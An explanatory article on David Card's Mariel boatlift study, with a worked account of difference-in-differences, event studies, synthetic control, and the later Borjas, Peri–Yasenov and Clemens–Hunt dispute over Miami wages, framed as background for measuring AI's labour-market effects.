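# Using the Mariel Boatlift Method to Measure AI's Effects on Jobs and Wages

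## The Mariel boatlift study and how difference-in-differences works

In the Mariel boatlift of 1980, about 125,000 people emigrated by boat from Cuba to Florida within a few months, and roughly half of them settled in Miami. Ten years later, the economist David Card used the episode to study how a sudden rise in the number of workers affects the pay and employment of those already there. He compared Miami with four similar cities, before and after the arrivals, and found almost no effect. The study became a standard example of difference-in-differences, a method that estimates the effect of a shock by taking the change in a group it hit and subtracting the change over the same period in a group it did not hit. Economists now apply the same logic to measure AI's effects on jobs and wages, comparing occupations, firms and workers that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed.

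### The boatlift

On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wished to leave could do so through the port of Mariel, and Cuban Americans in Florida set out to fetch their relatives. According to Stabile and Scheina's *U. S. Coast Guard Operations During the 1980 Cuban Exodus*, one fishing vessel and three small craft came back with refugees on 21 April, and three days later a thousand boats headed south in a single afternoon. By 3 June the United States had admitted more than 100,000 people, according to Borjas's *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Mariel Boatlift* gives the official total as 124,776.

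*The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card 1990) estimates that the boatlift increased Miami's labour force by 7 percent and the supply of less-skilled labour by more. Borjas later estimated that the labour force grew by 8.4 percent overall and that the number of workers without a high-school diploma grew by 18 percent. About 60 percent of the arrivals had no diploma, compared with roughly a quarter of Miami's existing workers.

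These percentages probably overstate the lasting increase. In *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, Peri and Yasenov (2015) counted 54,196 working-age arrivals in census data and found only 62 percent of them living in Miami in 1990. Miami's labour force was 659,400 just before the boatlift, so the arrivals equalled about 8 percent of it, and those who stayed about 5 percent.

### What economists expected

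The textbook model of a labour market gives a clear prediction, which Angrist (2024), in *Do Immigrants Take American Jobs?*, sets out for students at MIT. There are $n_1$ native workers, each supplying $h(w)$ hours at wage $w$. There are $n_2$ immigrants who work whatever the wage. Firms want $D(w)$ units of labour, fewer when the wage is higher. The wage settles where supply equals demand:

$$n_1 h(w) + n_2 = D(w)$$

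When $n_2$ rises, the wage has to fall until firms are willing to take on the extra labour, and at the lower wage some natives work less or stop working. In proportional terms the fall is

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} \approx \frac{s}{\eta - \varepsilon(1-\phi)}$$

where $s$ is the number of arrivals as a share of the workforce, $\eta$ is the elasticity of labour demand (a negative number: the percentage change in labour that firms want when the wage rises by 1 percent), $\varepsilon$ is the same elasticity for native labour supply, and $\phi$ is the immigrants' share of the workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that $\eta$ is −1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. An influx of 7 percent then lowers wages by a little under 5 percent and native employment by a little over 2 percent. For workers without a diploma, if they form a market of their own, the wage falls by more than 10 percent.

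The prediction should hold best soon after the shock, before firms have had time to buy equipment or change what they produce. Card studied that period and found little effect, which is why the result surprised people. The model makes the strong assumptions that immigrants and natives are interchangeable, and that immigrants bring no capital and buy nothing that would raise the demand for native labour. Any of these could fail in a real city, and Card suggested that Miami had absorbed the newcomers easily because it had already adjusted to earlier waves of immigrants.

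### Card's comparison

Comparing cities that have many immigrants with cities that have few would not have tested the prediction. Immigrants tend to settle where the labour market is already growing, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), its account of the economics prize that Card shared that year. High immigration would then coincide with rising wages even if each new arrival pushed wages down. Comparing Miami before and after 1980 would also fail, because a recession hit the whole country soon afterwards and the comparison would mix its effects with those of the refugees' arrival.

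The boatlift offered a way around the first problem because it was a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that hits some people or places and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Miami was the treated group, the one the shock hit. To deal with the second problem, Card needed a comparison group, places from which to estimate what would have happened in Miami without the boatlift. He chose Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) says these cities had roughly similar populations to Miami's and had followed similar trends before 1980. Card used data for 1979 to 1985 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey.

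Card reported "virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment rates of less-skilled workers", including Cubans who had immigrated earlier. In the working paper of the same title, Card (1989) reported more specifically that there was virtually no effect on the wages of non-Cubans over the whole period, and that unemployment did not rise among less-skilled Black workers or other non-Cubans. Later researchers have disputed the result, especially for people who had not finished high school.

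### The arithmetic

With two groups and two periods, the method needs only four averages. Write $\bar{Y}$ for the average outcome, such as the unemployment rate. The estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{treated, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{treated, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) applies the formula to unemployment rates from Card's paper. The figures are percentages, with standard errors in brackets.

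| | 1979 | 1981 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 5.1 (1.1) | 3.9 (0.9) | −1.2 (1.4) |
| Four comparison cities | 4.4 (0.3) | 4.3 (0.3) | −0.1 (0.4) |
| Miami minus comparison | 0.7 (1.1) | −0.4 (0.9) | −1.1 (1.5) |

The comparison uses 1979 and 1981 because the 1980 survey mixes interviews from before and after the boatlift. Unemployment in the comparison cities fell by 0.1 points. If Miami's rate had fallen by the same amount, it would have gone from 5.1 to 5.0 percent. The actual rate in 1981 was 3.9 percent, so the estimated effect is 3.9 − 5.0 = −1.1 points, which at face value means the boatlift lowered unemployment.

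This number describes only white people. According to the notes to Card's tables that Angrist reproduces, it covers all those in the labour force aged 16 to 61, including graduates and professionals who would not have competed with the refugees for work. Card's headline finding concerns less-skilled workers, and this table does not isolate them.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, is −1.1 ± 2.9 points, or −4.0 to +1.8. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large fall in unemployment to a rise of 1.8 points, which would be more than a third of the 5.0 percent expected without the boatlift. By the usual power calculation, a study with this standard error has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 4.2 points or larger. A rise of that size would have nearly doubled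 unemployment among white workers in Miami, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that the boatlift had no effect.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the standard errors treat each survey respondent as an independent observation. Peri and Yasenov point out that this leaves out shocks that hit a whole city at once, such as a big employer closing or a hotel boom. Interviewing more people in Miami would reduce the sampling error but not the error from a citywide shock. With only one treated city, the four averages can't separate such a shock from the effect of the boatlift.

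### The assumptions

The subtraction measures the boatlift's effect on Miami only if several assumptions hold. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three as crucial: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Card's data require a fourth assumption, that the composition of each group is stable, because the survey does not follow the same people from 1979 to 1981.

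The assumptions are easier to state with some notation. Let period 1 be before the shock and period 2 after it, and let $D = 1$ for the treated group and $D = 0$ for the comparison group. $Y_t(1)$ is the outcome in period $t$ if the group's city receives the shock in period 2, and $Y_t(0)$ is the outcome if no shock happens anywhere. We want to estimate $E[Y_2(1) - Y_2(0) \mid D = 1]$, the average effect on the treated group. Nobody can observe $Y_2(0)$ for Miami, because the boatlift happened, so we need the assumptions to infer its average from the data.

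Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount had there been no shock:

$$E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D = 1] = E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D = 0]$$

where $\Delta Y(0)$ stands for $Y_2(0) - Y_1(0)$, the change from period 1 to period 2 without a shock.

The two groups may start at different levels. Miami's unemployment rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than the comparison cities' in 1979, and the subtraction removes that gap. It cannot remove changes in the gap that are unrelated to the boatlift. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* (2025) derives the size of the resulting error for a model in which hidden characteristics matter more in some periods than in others. The error depends on how far the two groups differ in those characteristics, multiplied by how much the importance of the characteristics changes between the periods. If either is zero, the error disappears.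 A city that is unusually sensitive to recessions can therefore look like a perfect match through several calm years and become a bad one when a recession starts, and a recession did start soon after the boatlift.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether wage changes are measured in dollars or percentages. Suppose hourly pay in the comparison cities goes from \$10 to \$11 while Miami starts at \$8. If the trends are parallel in dollars, Miami should reach \$9 without the boatlift. If they are parallel in percentages, it should reach \$8.80. Both cannot be right, and the choice between them changes the estimated effect by 20 cents an hour. Most wage studies use logarithms, which amounts to choosing percentages.

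No anticipation means that the coming shock has not already changed outcomes in the earlier period:

$$E[Y_1(1) \mid D = 1] = E[Y_1(0) \mid D = 1]$$

If Miami's employers had known in 1979 that thousands of workers were coming, they might have held off hiring, and the "before" figure would already include part of the effect. Castro's announcement came with almost no warning, so the assumption that employers didn't anticipate the arrivals is about as safe for Miami as it can be for any event.

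A spillover is an effect of the shock on the comparison group. Ruling it out means that the comparison cities' actual outcomes are the ones they would have had if the boatlift had never taken place:

$$E[Y_2 \mid D = 0] = E[Y_2(0) \mid D = 0]$$

It is less certain that the boatlift left the comparison cities unaffected. About two in five of the working-age arrivals lived outside Miami by 1990. Native workers who would otherwise have moved to Miami may have gone elsewhere, and firms can move too. If enough of these people ended up in Tampa or Atlanta to lower wages there, wages in the comparison group would have fallen along with Miami's, and the subtraction would hide some of the harm. A few thousand people spread over four large metropolitan areas would probably not matter much. Still, the bias would be towards finding no effect, which is what Card found.

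Stable group composition requires that the mix of people in each group stays the same. If $X$ stands for characteristics such as age, schooling and origin, and $F$ for their distribution, then for each group $d$

$$F(X \mid D = d,\ t = 1) = F(X \mid D = d,\ t = 2)$$

The Cuban workers in Card's data show what happens when this fails. Card found that their unemployment rate was about 3 points higher in 1980–81 than earlier and later patterns would suggest. The boatlift had enlarged Miami's Cuban labour force by 20 percent. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023), which describes this unemployment finding as less known than Card's others, divides the 3 points by the 20 percent and concludes that for every 100 arrivals, 15 local Cubans were pushed into unemployment.

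The same 3-point rise in Cuban unemployment could also have come from a change in who was counted. After the boatlift, the newcomers made up 20 of every 120 Cuban workers, or one in six. If their unemployment rate was 18 points higher than the earlier immigrants' rate, the average would rise by 3 points even if the earlier immigrants' rate did not change. A gap that large is quite believable for people who had just arrived, many of them with little schooling. The survey did not record country of birth before 1994, so the published averages cannot show whether the boatlift cost earlier immigrants their jobs or only added newcomers with higher unemployment to the group.

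### Event studies

The two-period version throws away most of Card's data, which run for seven years. An event study keeps them. It is a difference-in-differences estimate reported separately for each period before and after the shock. The usual regression, as *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) gives it, is in substance

$$Y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k \, \mathbf{1}\{t - G_i = k\} + e_{it}$$

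The term $a_i$ captures permanent differences between cities, which are the units here, and $b_t$ captures whatever affects all cities in year $t$. $G_i$ is the year the shock reaches city $i$, so $k$ counts years from the shock. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 in the matching year and 0 otherwise, and it is always 0 for cities the shock never reaches. The regression omits the year just before the shock, $k = -1$, as the baseline. Each $\beta_k$ then measures how much the gap between the treated and comparison groups has changed relative to that year.

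Card's published averages are enough to build a rough one. The rates below are for Hispanic workers and come from the table that Angrist reproduces. The Miami rates exclude Cubans. The last two columns are calculated from the others by subtraction and from the table's standard errors, again treating respondents as independent.

| Year | Miami, % | Comparison cities, % | Change in gap since 1979 | Standard error |
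|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 6.3 | 6.3 | baseline | |
| 1980 | 7.7 | 8.7 | −1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1981 | 11.8 | 8.3 | +3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1982 | 9.1 | 12.1 | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1983 | 7.5 | 11.8 | −4.3 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | 12.1 | 9.8 | +2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1985 | 3.7 | 9.3 | −5.6 | 3.1 |

Comparing only 1979 with 1981 would suggest that the boatlift raised unemployment in this group by 3.5 points, while comparing 1979 with 1982 would suggest that it lowered unemployment by 3 points. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Changes in the labour market wouldn't explain such erratic swings, which are mostly sampling noise. This is obvious when all the years are shown together, but a single before-and-after comparison hides it.

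Event studies can also check whether the two groups were already drifting apart before the shock. If they were, the estimates for those years show a pre-trend, and parallel trends becomes hard to believe. Card's series can't be checked this way because it has only one year before the boatlift, and that year serves as the baseline. Card had to support the choice of cities with other evidence that they resembled Miami. Peri and Yasenov call that choice somewhat arbitrary and note that nobody tested it formally at the time.

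Longer series help, though less than many published graphs suggest. Researchers often take confidence intervals that include zero in the earlier years as support for parallel trends. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) calls that inference statistically invalid. With standard errors above 3 points, as in the Hispanic figures, almost any pre-trend would pass. The paper proposes equivalence testing, in which the researcher names a difference small enough to ignore and then has to show that the pre-shock differences are smaller than that. Even then, pre-shock data can't prove parallel trends, because the assumption is about what would have happened in the later period without the shock.

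### Why the boatlift suited the method

Most of the problems that can affect difference-in-differences are less severe in the Miami study than almost anywhere else, more because of the boatlift itself than because of the statistics.

Most importantly, the boatlift was caused by political trouble in Cuba and had nothing to do with Miami's demand for labour. The refugees went to Miami because the people who fetched them lived in South Florida. Borjas traces that community to the Pan American flights that carried almost all the early refugees out of Cuba, which landed only in Miami. Wages in the city probably had little to do with their choice of Miami. This removes the usual worry that immigrants pick places that are about to do well, and it makes the assumption of parallel trends easier to accept.

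The speed of the boatlift also mattered, because most of the arrivals came within six weeks, which gives a clear before and after to compare. Firms and workers had no chance to prepare, and an estimate for the following year captures their early response. If the same number of people had arrived over ten years, there would have been no clear date separating before from after, and the effects of their arrival would have been mixed with those of every other change in that decade.

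Because the shock was concentrated in Miami, other American cities could serve as comparisons. If the refugees had spread evenly across the country, the national labour force would have grown by a tiny fraction and every city would have been affected. Concentration also made the shock large in Miami, which Hull and colleagues stress. The intervals above show why a large shock is needed, because surveys reached only about 150 non-Cuban workers without a diploma in Miami each year, too few to detect the effect of a 1 percent influx.

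Researchers could also measure the size of the shock, at least roughly, because officials recorded the arrivals and the census later recorded their schooling. Dividing the change in wages by the change in the number of workers gives an elasticity, which can be used in a model or a forecast for another city. Without a count of the arrivals, a researcher couldn't tell whether a fall in wages of, say, 3 percent was a weak response to a large influx or a strong response to a small one.

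An estimate from Miami may not apply to other cities. The boatlift was a clean experiment because the city's Cuban community drew the refugees there, but that community was also partly why Miami was unusual. Miami had been taking in Cubans for twenty years, and a place without that history might have responded quite differently to the same 7 percent increase in its labor force.

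## Why later studies of Miami reached different results

In 2015, 25 years after Card's study, George Borjas reanalyzed the same government survey and concluded that the boatlift had cut the pay of Miami's least-educated men by 10 to 30 percent. Three months later, Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov reported no fall in pay. In 2017, Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt argued that a change in who answered the survey had produced Borjas's result. The researchers disagreed about which workers to follow, which cities to compare with Miami and which of the survey's two wage files to trust. Depending on those choices, the estimate ranges from a fall of about 30 percent to a small rise.

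### Matching the workers to the arrivals

Borjas started from the fact that the refugees competed more with some workers than with others. He estimated that 32,500 of the 55,700 refugees who joined Miami's labour force had no high school diploma. They increased the number of workers without a diploma in Miami by 18.4 percent, while the number of college graduates grew by only 3.4 percent. Any harm should therefore show up mainly among high school dropouts, but Card had reported separate results only for the Black workers in that group.

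A broader average could easily have hidden such harm. If dropouts' wages had fallen by 20 percent and nobody else's had changed, the average wage across all workers would have fallen by about 5 percent, because dropouts were 27 percent of Miami's workforce. The average among workers with a high school education or less would have fallen by about 10 percent.

Borjas narrowed the group further, to non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59. He left out Hispanic workers because that was the closest the survey let him get to studying only people born in the United States. He left out women because they were entering the workforce at different rates in different cities. Between 1970 and 1990, women's share of workers rose by almost 10 percentage points in Anaheim, California, but by only 2 in Miami. Both exclusions were reasonable, but the narrower group was very small. Before 1990, the main wage file included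 an average of 19.5 such men in Miami a year.

That file comes from the March round of the Current Population Survey, which records people's earnings in the previous calendar year. The other file records usual weekly pay for the "outgoing rotation group", households at the end of a run of monthly interviews. It began in 1979 and included about 41 of these men a year in the 1980s. The table gives Borjas's estimates for 1981–86 relative to 1977–79, converted here from logarithms to percentages.

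| Comparison cities | Men, March file | Men, rotation file | Men and women, March file | Men and women, rotation file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card's four | −24 | −7 | −17 | −4 |
| Four with similar job growth | −30 | −12 | −20 | −7 |
| Four with similar low-skill job growth | −24 | −8 | −17 | −4 |
| Synthetic control | −29 | −14 | −16 | −7 |
| All 43 other cities | −24 | −8 | −17 | −4 |

The estimates are all negative, ranging from -4 to -30 percent. The source of the data matters more than the choice of cities, because switching from the March file to the rotation file cuts each estimate by at least half. Adding women to the sample shrinks the estimates further. Three of the five estimates in the last column are less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so they are not significant at the 5 percent level.

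Borjas turned the results for men into an elasticity by dividing the change in wages by the increase in dropouts, rounded to 20 percent. The two ends of the range are

$$\frac{-10\%}{20\%} = -0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-30\%}{20\%} = -1.5$$

The unrounded 18.4 percent gives −0.54 and −1.63. Borjas had earlier estimated the figure at only −0.3 to −0.4 by comparing skill groups across the whole country.

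Theory offers another yardstick. In an earlier version of their paper, Peri and Yasenov worked out what a standard model predicts when capital and technology stay fixed. Let $\alpha$ be capital's share of income, $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between dropouts and other workers, $L$ the total workforce and $L_d$ the number of dropouts. Then

$$\Delta \ln w_d = -\alpha\,\Delta \ln L + \frac{1}{\sigma}(\Delta \ln L - \Delta \ln L_d)$$

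With $\alpha = 0.33$, $\sigma = 2$, and increases of 8 and 18 percent, the predicted wage change is −0.026 − 0.050, a fall of 7.6 percent. Borjas's rotation-file estimates for men are one to two times that size. His March estimates are three to four times the predicted fall, which is hard to reconcile with a model that already leaves out everything firms might do to absorb the newcomers.

The timing of the wage drop also fits poorly with the boatlift as its cause. In the March file, the wages of male dropouts in Miami, measured against Card's cities, were 18 percent lower in 1981–83, 31 percent lower in 1984–86, and almost back to normal by 1990–92. Borjas acknowledges that theory predicts the largest effect at the start, and suggests that wages may have been slow to adjust. David Roodman, who re-ran both Card's and Borjas's calculations for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2015, plotted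 the data year by year and saw a long decline with no sharp break in 1980. Borjas's graphs use three-year averages, which make a gradual decline hard to tell from a sudden drop. Roodman also found that, in the rotation file, the wages of women without a diploma rose after the boatlift.

### The choice of comparison cities

Borjas also had a good objection to Card's comparison group. Card had picked the four cities partly because their employment grew at a similar pace to Miami's in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but his figures ran to 1984 and so included years after the boatlift. If the refugees' arrival slowed job growth in Miami, choosing cities with similar growth in those years would select ones that had slowed for some other reason, and the comparison would hide part of the effect.

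Borjas instead chose comparison cities using earlier data. Between 1977–78 and 1979–80, employment grew by 15.3 percent in Miami and by 6.9 percent on average in Card's cities. The four cities with employment growth closest to Miami's were Anaheim, Rochester, Nassau-Suffolk and San Jose. In the March file, male dropouts' pay in Miami fell by 22 percent between 1979 and 1985 relative to Card's cities, and by 35 percent relative to these four.

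To show that the finding did not depend on which comparison cities he chose, Borjas then estimated the effect against all 123,410 possible groups of four cities from the 43 available. The average estimate was a wage drop of about 25 percent in the March file and 8 percent in the rotation file, and nearly all the March estimates were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the choice of comparison cities did not create the result. It does not rule out an error in the Miami figures, however, because every comparison uses the same twenty or so men in Miami each year. If their average wage is off by 15 percent in some year, that error affects all the estimates.

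Peri and Yasenov also questioned the period Borjas used to match Miami with other cities. Among the 32 cities with data back to 1972, they rank Miami 9th for employment growth over the two years he used, but 19th one year earlier and 25th over the whole of 1972–79. Miami's average wage growth over those seven years was the lowest of the 32. Borjas had mistaken Miami for a booming city and so compared it with cities that were growing faster.

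### Synthetic control

Peri and Yasenov chose synthetic control because they wanted to leave less to the researcher's judgement. The method replaces a hand-picked comparison group with a weighted average of untreated cities, and sets the weights so that the average matches the treated city's past.

They began with the 43 other cities in the survey and described each by its characteristics before the boatlift. These included the outcome under study in several earlier years, and the shares of workers who were low-skilled, Hispanic or in manufacturing. A computer then looked for the weights $w_j$ that brought the weighted average of the cities as close as possible to Miami:

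$$\min_{w} \sum_{m} v_m \Big(G_{m0} - \sum_{j} w_j G_{mj}\Big)^2 \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $G_{m0}$ is Miami's value for characteristic $m$, $G_{mj}$ is city $j$'s value, and $v_m$ sets how much each characteristic counts. Because no weight can be negative and the weights add up to one, the result is always a weighted average of real cities. For the weekly wages of dropouts, the weights were about 44 percent New Orleans, 30 percent New York and 25 percent Baltimore, none of which Card had used.

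The next step is to check the fit. If the blend did not follow Miami's wages through the 1970s, there is little reason to think it shows what would have happened to them in the 1980s. If the fit is acceptable, the estimated effect in year $t$ is the gap between the two, judged against the gap before the boatlift:

$$\hat{\delta}_t = Y_{0t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

The method needs a long run of earlier data. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* illustrates this with an invented example in which a city has the values 420 and 480 in the two years before a shock. Among the comparison cities, A has 400 and 450, B has 440 and 510, and C has 500 and 600. A blend of half A and half B matches the treated city exactly in both years, and so does a blend of four-fifths A and one-fifth C. If B and C diverge after the shock, the two blends give different estimates of its effect, and the researcher can't use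 the earlier data to choose between them.

The synthetic control method still leaves researchers with an important choice about which characteristics to use when matching cities. When Borjas used the share of Hispanic workers, his synthetic Miami was mostly Los Angeles and Greensboro. When he used the share of Cuban workers instead, it was made up of Newark, Greensboro and Tampa.

Peri and Yasenov used the rotation file and a broader sample, all non-Cuban dropouts aged 19 to 65. They found that weekly wages in 1981–82 were 1.5 percent lower in Miami than in the synthetic city, relative to 1979, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Hourly wages were about 1 percent higher. They concluded that Card had been right. But the 95 percent confidence interval for weekly wages, taken at face value, runs from about −9 to +7 percent, which includes the 7.6 percent fall that their model predicts.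 They say they cannot rule out a fall of 3 or 4 percent.

One of Peri and Yasenov's results points the other way. Unemployment among dropouts rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the synthetic city, more than twice the standard error of 2.1. They give this little weight because the gap had also been 3.4 points higher in the mid-1970s than in 1979, which suggests that 1979 was the unusual year. That is a fair reading, but it also means the synthetic city did not track Miami's unemployment very well.

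They then changed Borjas's method into their own, one choice at a time, to see how each choice affected the estimate. Their copy of his method in the March file put wages 0.327 log points lower in 1981–83, compared with 0.257 in his published estimate. A fall of 0.10 log points is about 10 percent, and a fall of 0.30 is about 26 percent. Extending the data back to 1972 reduced the fall to 0.247. Dropping the three-year averaging reduced it to 0.147 and doubled the standard error, from 0.052 to 0.103. With their own sample and synthetic city, the fall was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.068. In the rotation file, the same changes turned a fall of 0.200 into a rise of 0.049.

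The March estimate at the end of that sequence is a fall of 0.11 log points, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.02. That fall is at the lower end of Borjas's range. For the March file, the two sides disagree as much about precision as about the size of the effect.

Peri and Yasenov think the March file is too noisy to settle the matter. For 1979, they compared each city's average wage for dropouts with the figure from the much larger 1980 census. The typical error was about 12 percent in the March file and 7 percent in the rotation file. With independent, normally distributed errors of 12 percent, two cities with identical wages would appear to differ by 13.5 percent on average. These error estimates come from their broad sample, which included 62 people in Miami that year, compared with 17 in Borjas's. They also split Miami's dropouts in 27 ways by sex, age and ethnicity. Wages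 in the smallest groups swung widely in both directions. Hispanic women's pay jumped in the same years that pay was lowest for the men in Borjas's sample.

In a 2016 reply, Borjas objected to the broader sample used in the first version of Peri and Yasenov's paper. The sample counted 16- to 18-year-olds as dropouts, although almost all of them were still at school. It also included non-Cuban Hispanics, at least a third of whom had immigrated during the 1980s. New immigrants earn little at first, so their arrival would lower average wages in a comparison city that received many of them, such as Los Angeles. That drop would be unrelated to the boatlift, but it would hide a fall in Miami's wages when the cities were compared.

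In later versions of their paper, Peri and Yasenov removed the teenagers and adjusted wages for age, sex and ethnicity, and still found that wages did not fall. The point about recent immigrants is harder to dismiss, because they could not be identified in the survey data. Peri and Yasenov looked at Black dropouts separately and found only small gaps in 1980–83, although that group was also small.

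### A change in who answered the survey

Clemens and Hunt accepted that measured wages had fallen in Borjas's sample and looked for another cause. On the website of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Clemens explained that the Census Bureau had been under pressure to count low-skilled Black men better, particularly in Miami. In the March file, the Black share of Borjas's Miami sample rose from about a third to two-thirds around the time of the boatlift and reached 91 percent in the 1985 survey. Black dropouts in Miami earned much less than other dropouts, so the average would have fallen even if nobody's pay had changed.

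The arithmetic is simple. If $p$ is the Black share of the sample and each group's wage stays fixed, the average changes by $\Delta p$ times the wage gap between the groups. Between 1979 and 1985 the share rose by 51 points more in Miami than in Borjas's main comparison cities, and the gap was 49 percent:

$$0.51 \times (-0.49) = -0.25$$

The average would fall by 25 percent even if no one's wage changed, which is enough to account for most or all of the decline Borjas found. In the broader group with a high school education or less, the same shift in the sample would have lowered the average by only 2 or 3 percent, too little for Card to have noticed. The shift would also explain the gap between the two wage files, because the Black share rose about three times as much in the March file as in the rotation file, and Borjas's March estimate was about three times as large.

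Borjas replied that the dates do not fit. The March survey records the previous year's earnings, so the men interviewed in March 1980, before the first boats arrived, reported their 1979 earnings. The table shows Borjas's published age-adjusted wages as changes since 1979.

| Year of earnings | Dropouts' wages, change since 1979, % | Black share of sample, % | Men in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | −8 | 36 | 22 |
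| 1979 | 0 | 63 | 17 |
| 1980 | −12 | 66 | 18 |
| 1981 | −15 | 65 | 20 |
| 1982 | −20 | 67 | 27 |
| 1983 | −37 | 63 | 18 |
| 1984 | −40 | 91 | 16 |
| 1985 | −40 | 75 | 15 |

The Black share jumped between 1978 and 1979, when wages rose slightly. It then stayed flat until 1983, while wages fell by more than a third. Borjas repeated the analysis with 1979 and 1980 as the "before" period, which removes the jump. Relative to all other cities, the fall in wages for 1984–86 changed little, from 0.393 to 0.385 log points.

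In a second post for the Center for Global Development, Clemens conceded the point about 1979 but called it irrelevant, because that year's average rests on nine Black men and eight others. In his view, the regression is affected by the large increase in the Black share from the earlier years as a group to the later ones. Borjas's decision to restart the comparison in 1979 answers that argument for the years up to 1983, but not for 1984, when the Black share jumped again. The new baseline also consists of 35 interviews, half of them from the year with the highest wages in the table. A change in racial mix can't explain the fall in wages between 1979 and 1983, but chance could explain some of it.

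Both sides also adjusted wages for race, and the results again depended on the method. Borjas assumed that the wage gap between Black and other workers was the same in every city. After that adjustment, Miami wages in 1984–86 were still about 25 percent lower than in the synthetic city in the March file, and 11 percent lower in the rotation file. Clemens let the gap differ between cities, which removed more than half of the original March effect. Letting the gap among dropouts differ between cities removed all of the effect relative to Card's cities. Relative to Borjas's cities, wages still fell by 5 to 8 percent, but Clemens could not distinguish this fall from zero.

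Clemens acknowledges a serious weakness in the last adjustment. If the boatlift mainly hurt Black dropouts, giving them their own wage gap in Miami removes the effect under study. It is quite possible that they were hurt most, since Black workers made up 55 percent of Miami's non-Hispanic dropouts in the 1980 census. Looking at the other dropouts alone does not help, because the March file has only about six of them per year after 1980. Looking only at Black dropouts makes it hard to separate the boatlift's effect from the effects of the change in survey coverage and of a wave of low-paid Haitian immigrants who reached Miami in the same year.

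### Inference with one treated city

Peri and Yasenov pointed out that Card's standard errors leave out shocks common to a whole city. Even perfect wage data would not solve this problem. Researchers cannot use Miami alone to estimate how large such shocks are, because there is no second Miami to compare it with. They have to use other cities instead, assuming that shocks in Miami are about as large as elsewhere.

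The usual way to do this is a placebo test. The researcher treats each of the other cities as if it had received the boatlift, builds a synthetic control for it and records the gap. If Miami's gap is well outside the range of the others, chance is an unlikely explanation. In Peri and Yasenov's test, wages in cities that had received no boatlift differed from their synthetic controls by up to 20 percent in either direction. Miami's wages showed no unusual fall, but Peri and Yasenov warned that this much variation would make effects of 5 or 6 percent hard to detect.

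Borjas ran the same kind of test on the narrower sample, and Miami had the largest fall of all 44 cities in both files. If all the averages were equally noisy, the chance of one particular city coming last by luck would be 1 in 44, or about 2 percent. But only 8 of the 32 cities that Peri and Yasenov checked had fewer men in Borjas's sample than Miami, so Miami's average was noisier than most and more likely to land at one end of the ranking by chance. The 2 percent also holds only for a single group chosen in advance, and the 27 overlapping groups show how many others a researcher could have picked.

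Even a low ranking for Miami would not show what caused it. Riots that killed 18 people broke out in the city within a month of the first arrivals, and Miami was becoming a centre of the cocaine trade. Borjas describes both and accepts that they affected the economy in ways the model does not capture.

The best-known placebo test in this debate used a different date. In 1994 Castro again let people leave, but the United States diverted the boats to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, writing in 1999, treated this as a boatlift "that did not happen" and applied Card's method to it with Card's comparison cities. As Peri and Yasenov report the figures, Black unemployment between 1993 and 1995 rose by 3.6 points in Miami and fell by 2.7 points in the comparison cities. The estimated effect of an event that never took place was therefore

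$$3.6 - (-2.7) = 6.3 \text{ points}$$

and it was statistically significant. If the method can produce that from nothing, an estimate of similar size for 1980, or one of zero, says little about the refugees.

Borjas objected that the event did happen, because the 2000 census, taken after Angrist and Krueger wrote, showed that many of the people held at Guantánamo had later reached the United States. He calls their arrival in 1994 and 1995 "Little Mariel", and Roodman estimates that it was about half the size of the original. The test was therefore not a clean placebo, and some of the 6.3 points could be a real effect. That effect would be strangely large, since Card had found almost none after an influx twice as big. The government also redesigned the survey in 1994, which affected its employment measures.

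Peri and Yasenov repeated the 1994 exercise with synthetic control and found no fall in wages. They offer this as a sign that their method does not find effects where there are none. If Borjas is right about the arrivals, however, the exercise is another estimate of how immigration affects wages, from a smaller influx and with the same noisy data, and cannot serve as that test.

### Broad groups and narrow groups

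Nobody has found a large effect on Miami's workforce as a whole, and Borjas found no unusual fall in wages for men who had finished high school. A fall of 20 to 30 percent in dropouts' wages is hard to believe, because it appears only in the smaller wage file. The effect on their wages could still be anything from zero to a fall of about 10 percent. Clemens is probably right that the surviving survey data "have little more to tell".

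Other data sources have not resolved the disagreement. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* uses a survey that interviews the same people every year, which avoids the problem of a changing sample, and finds some fall in pay among men without a college degree. But the treated group has only 25 of these men, and it covers all of Florida rather than just Miami because the public data identify only their state.

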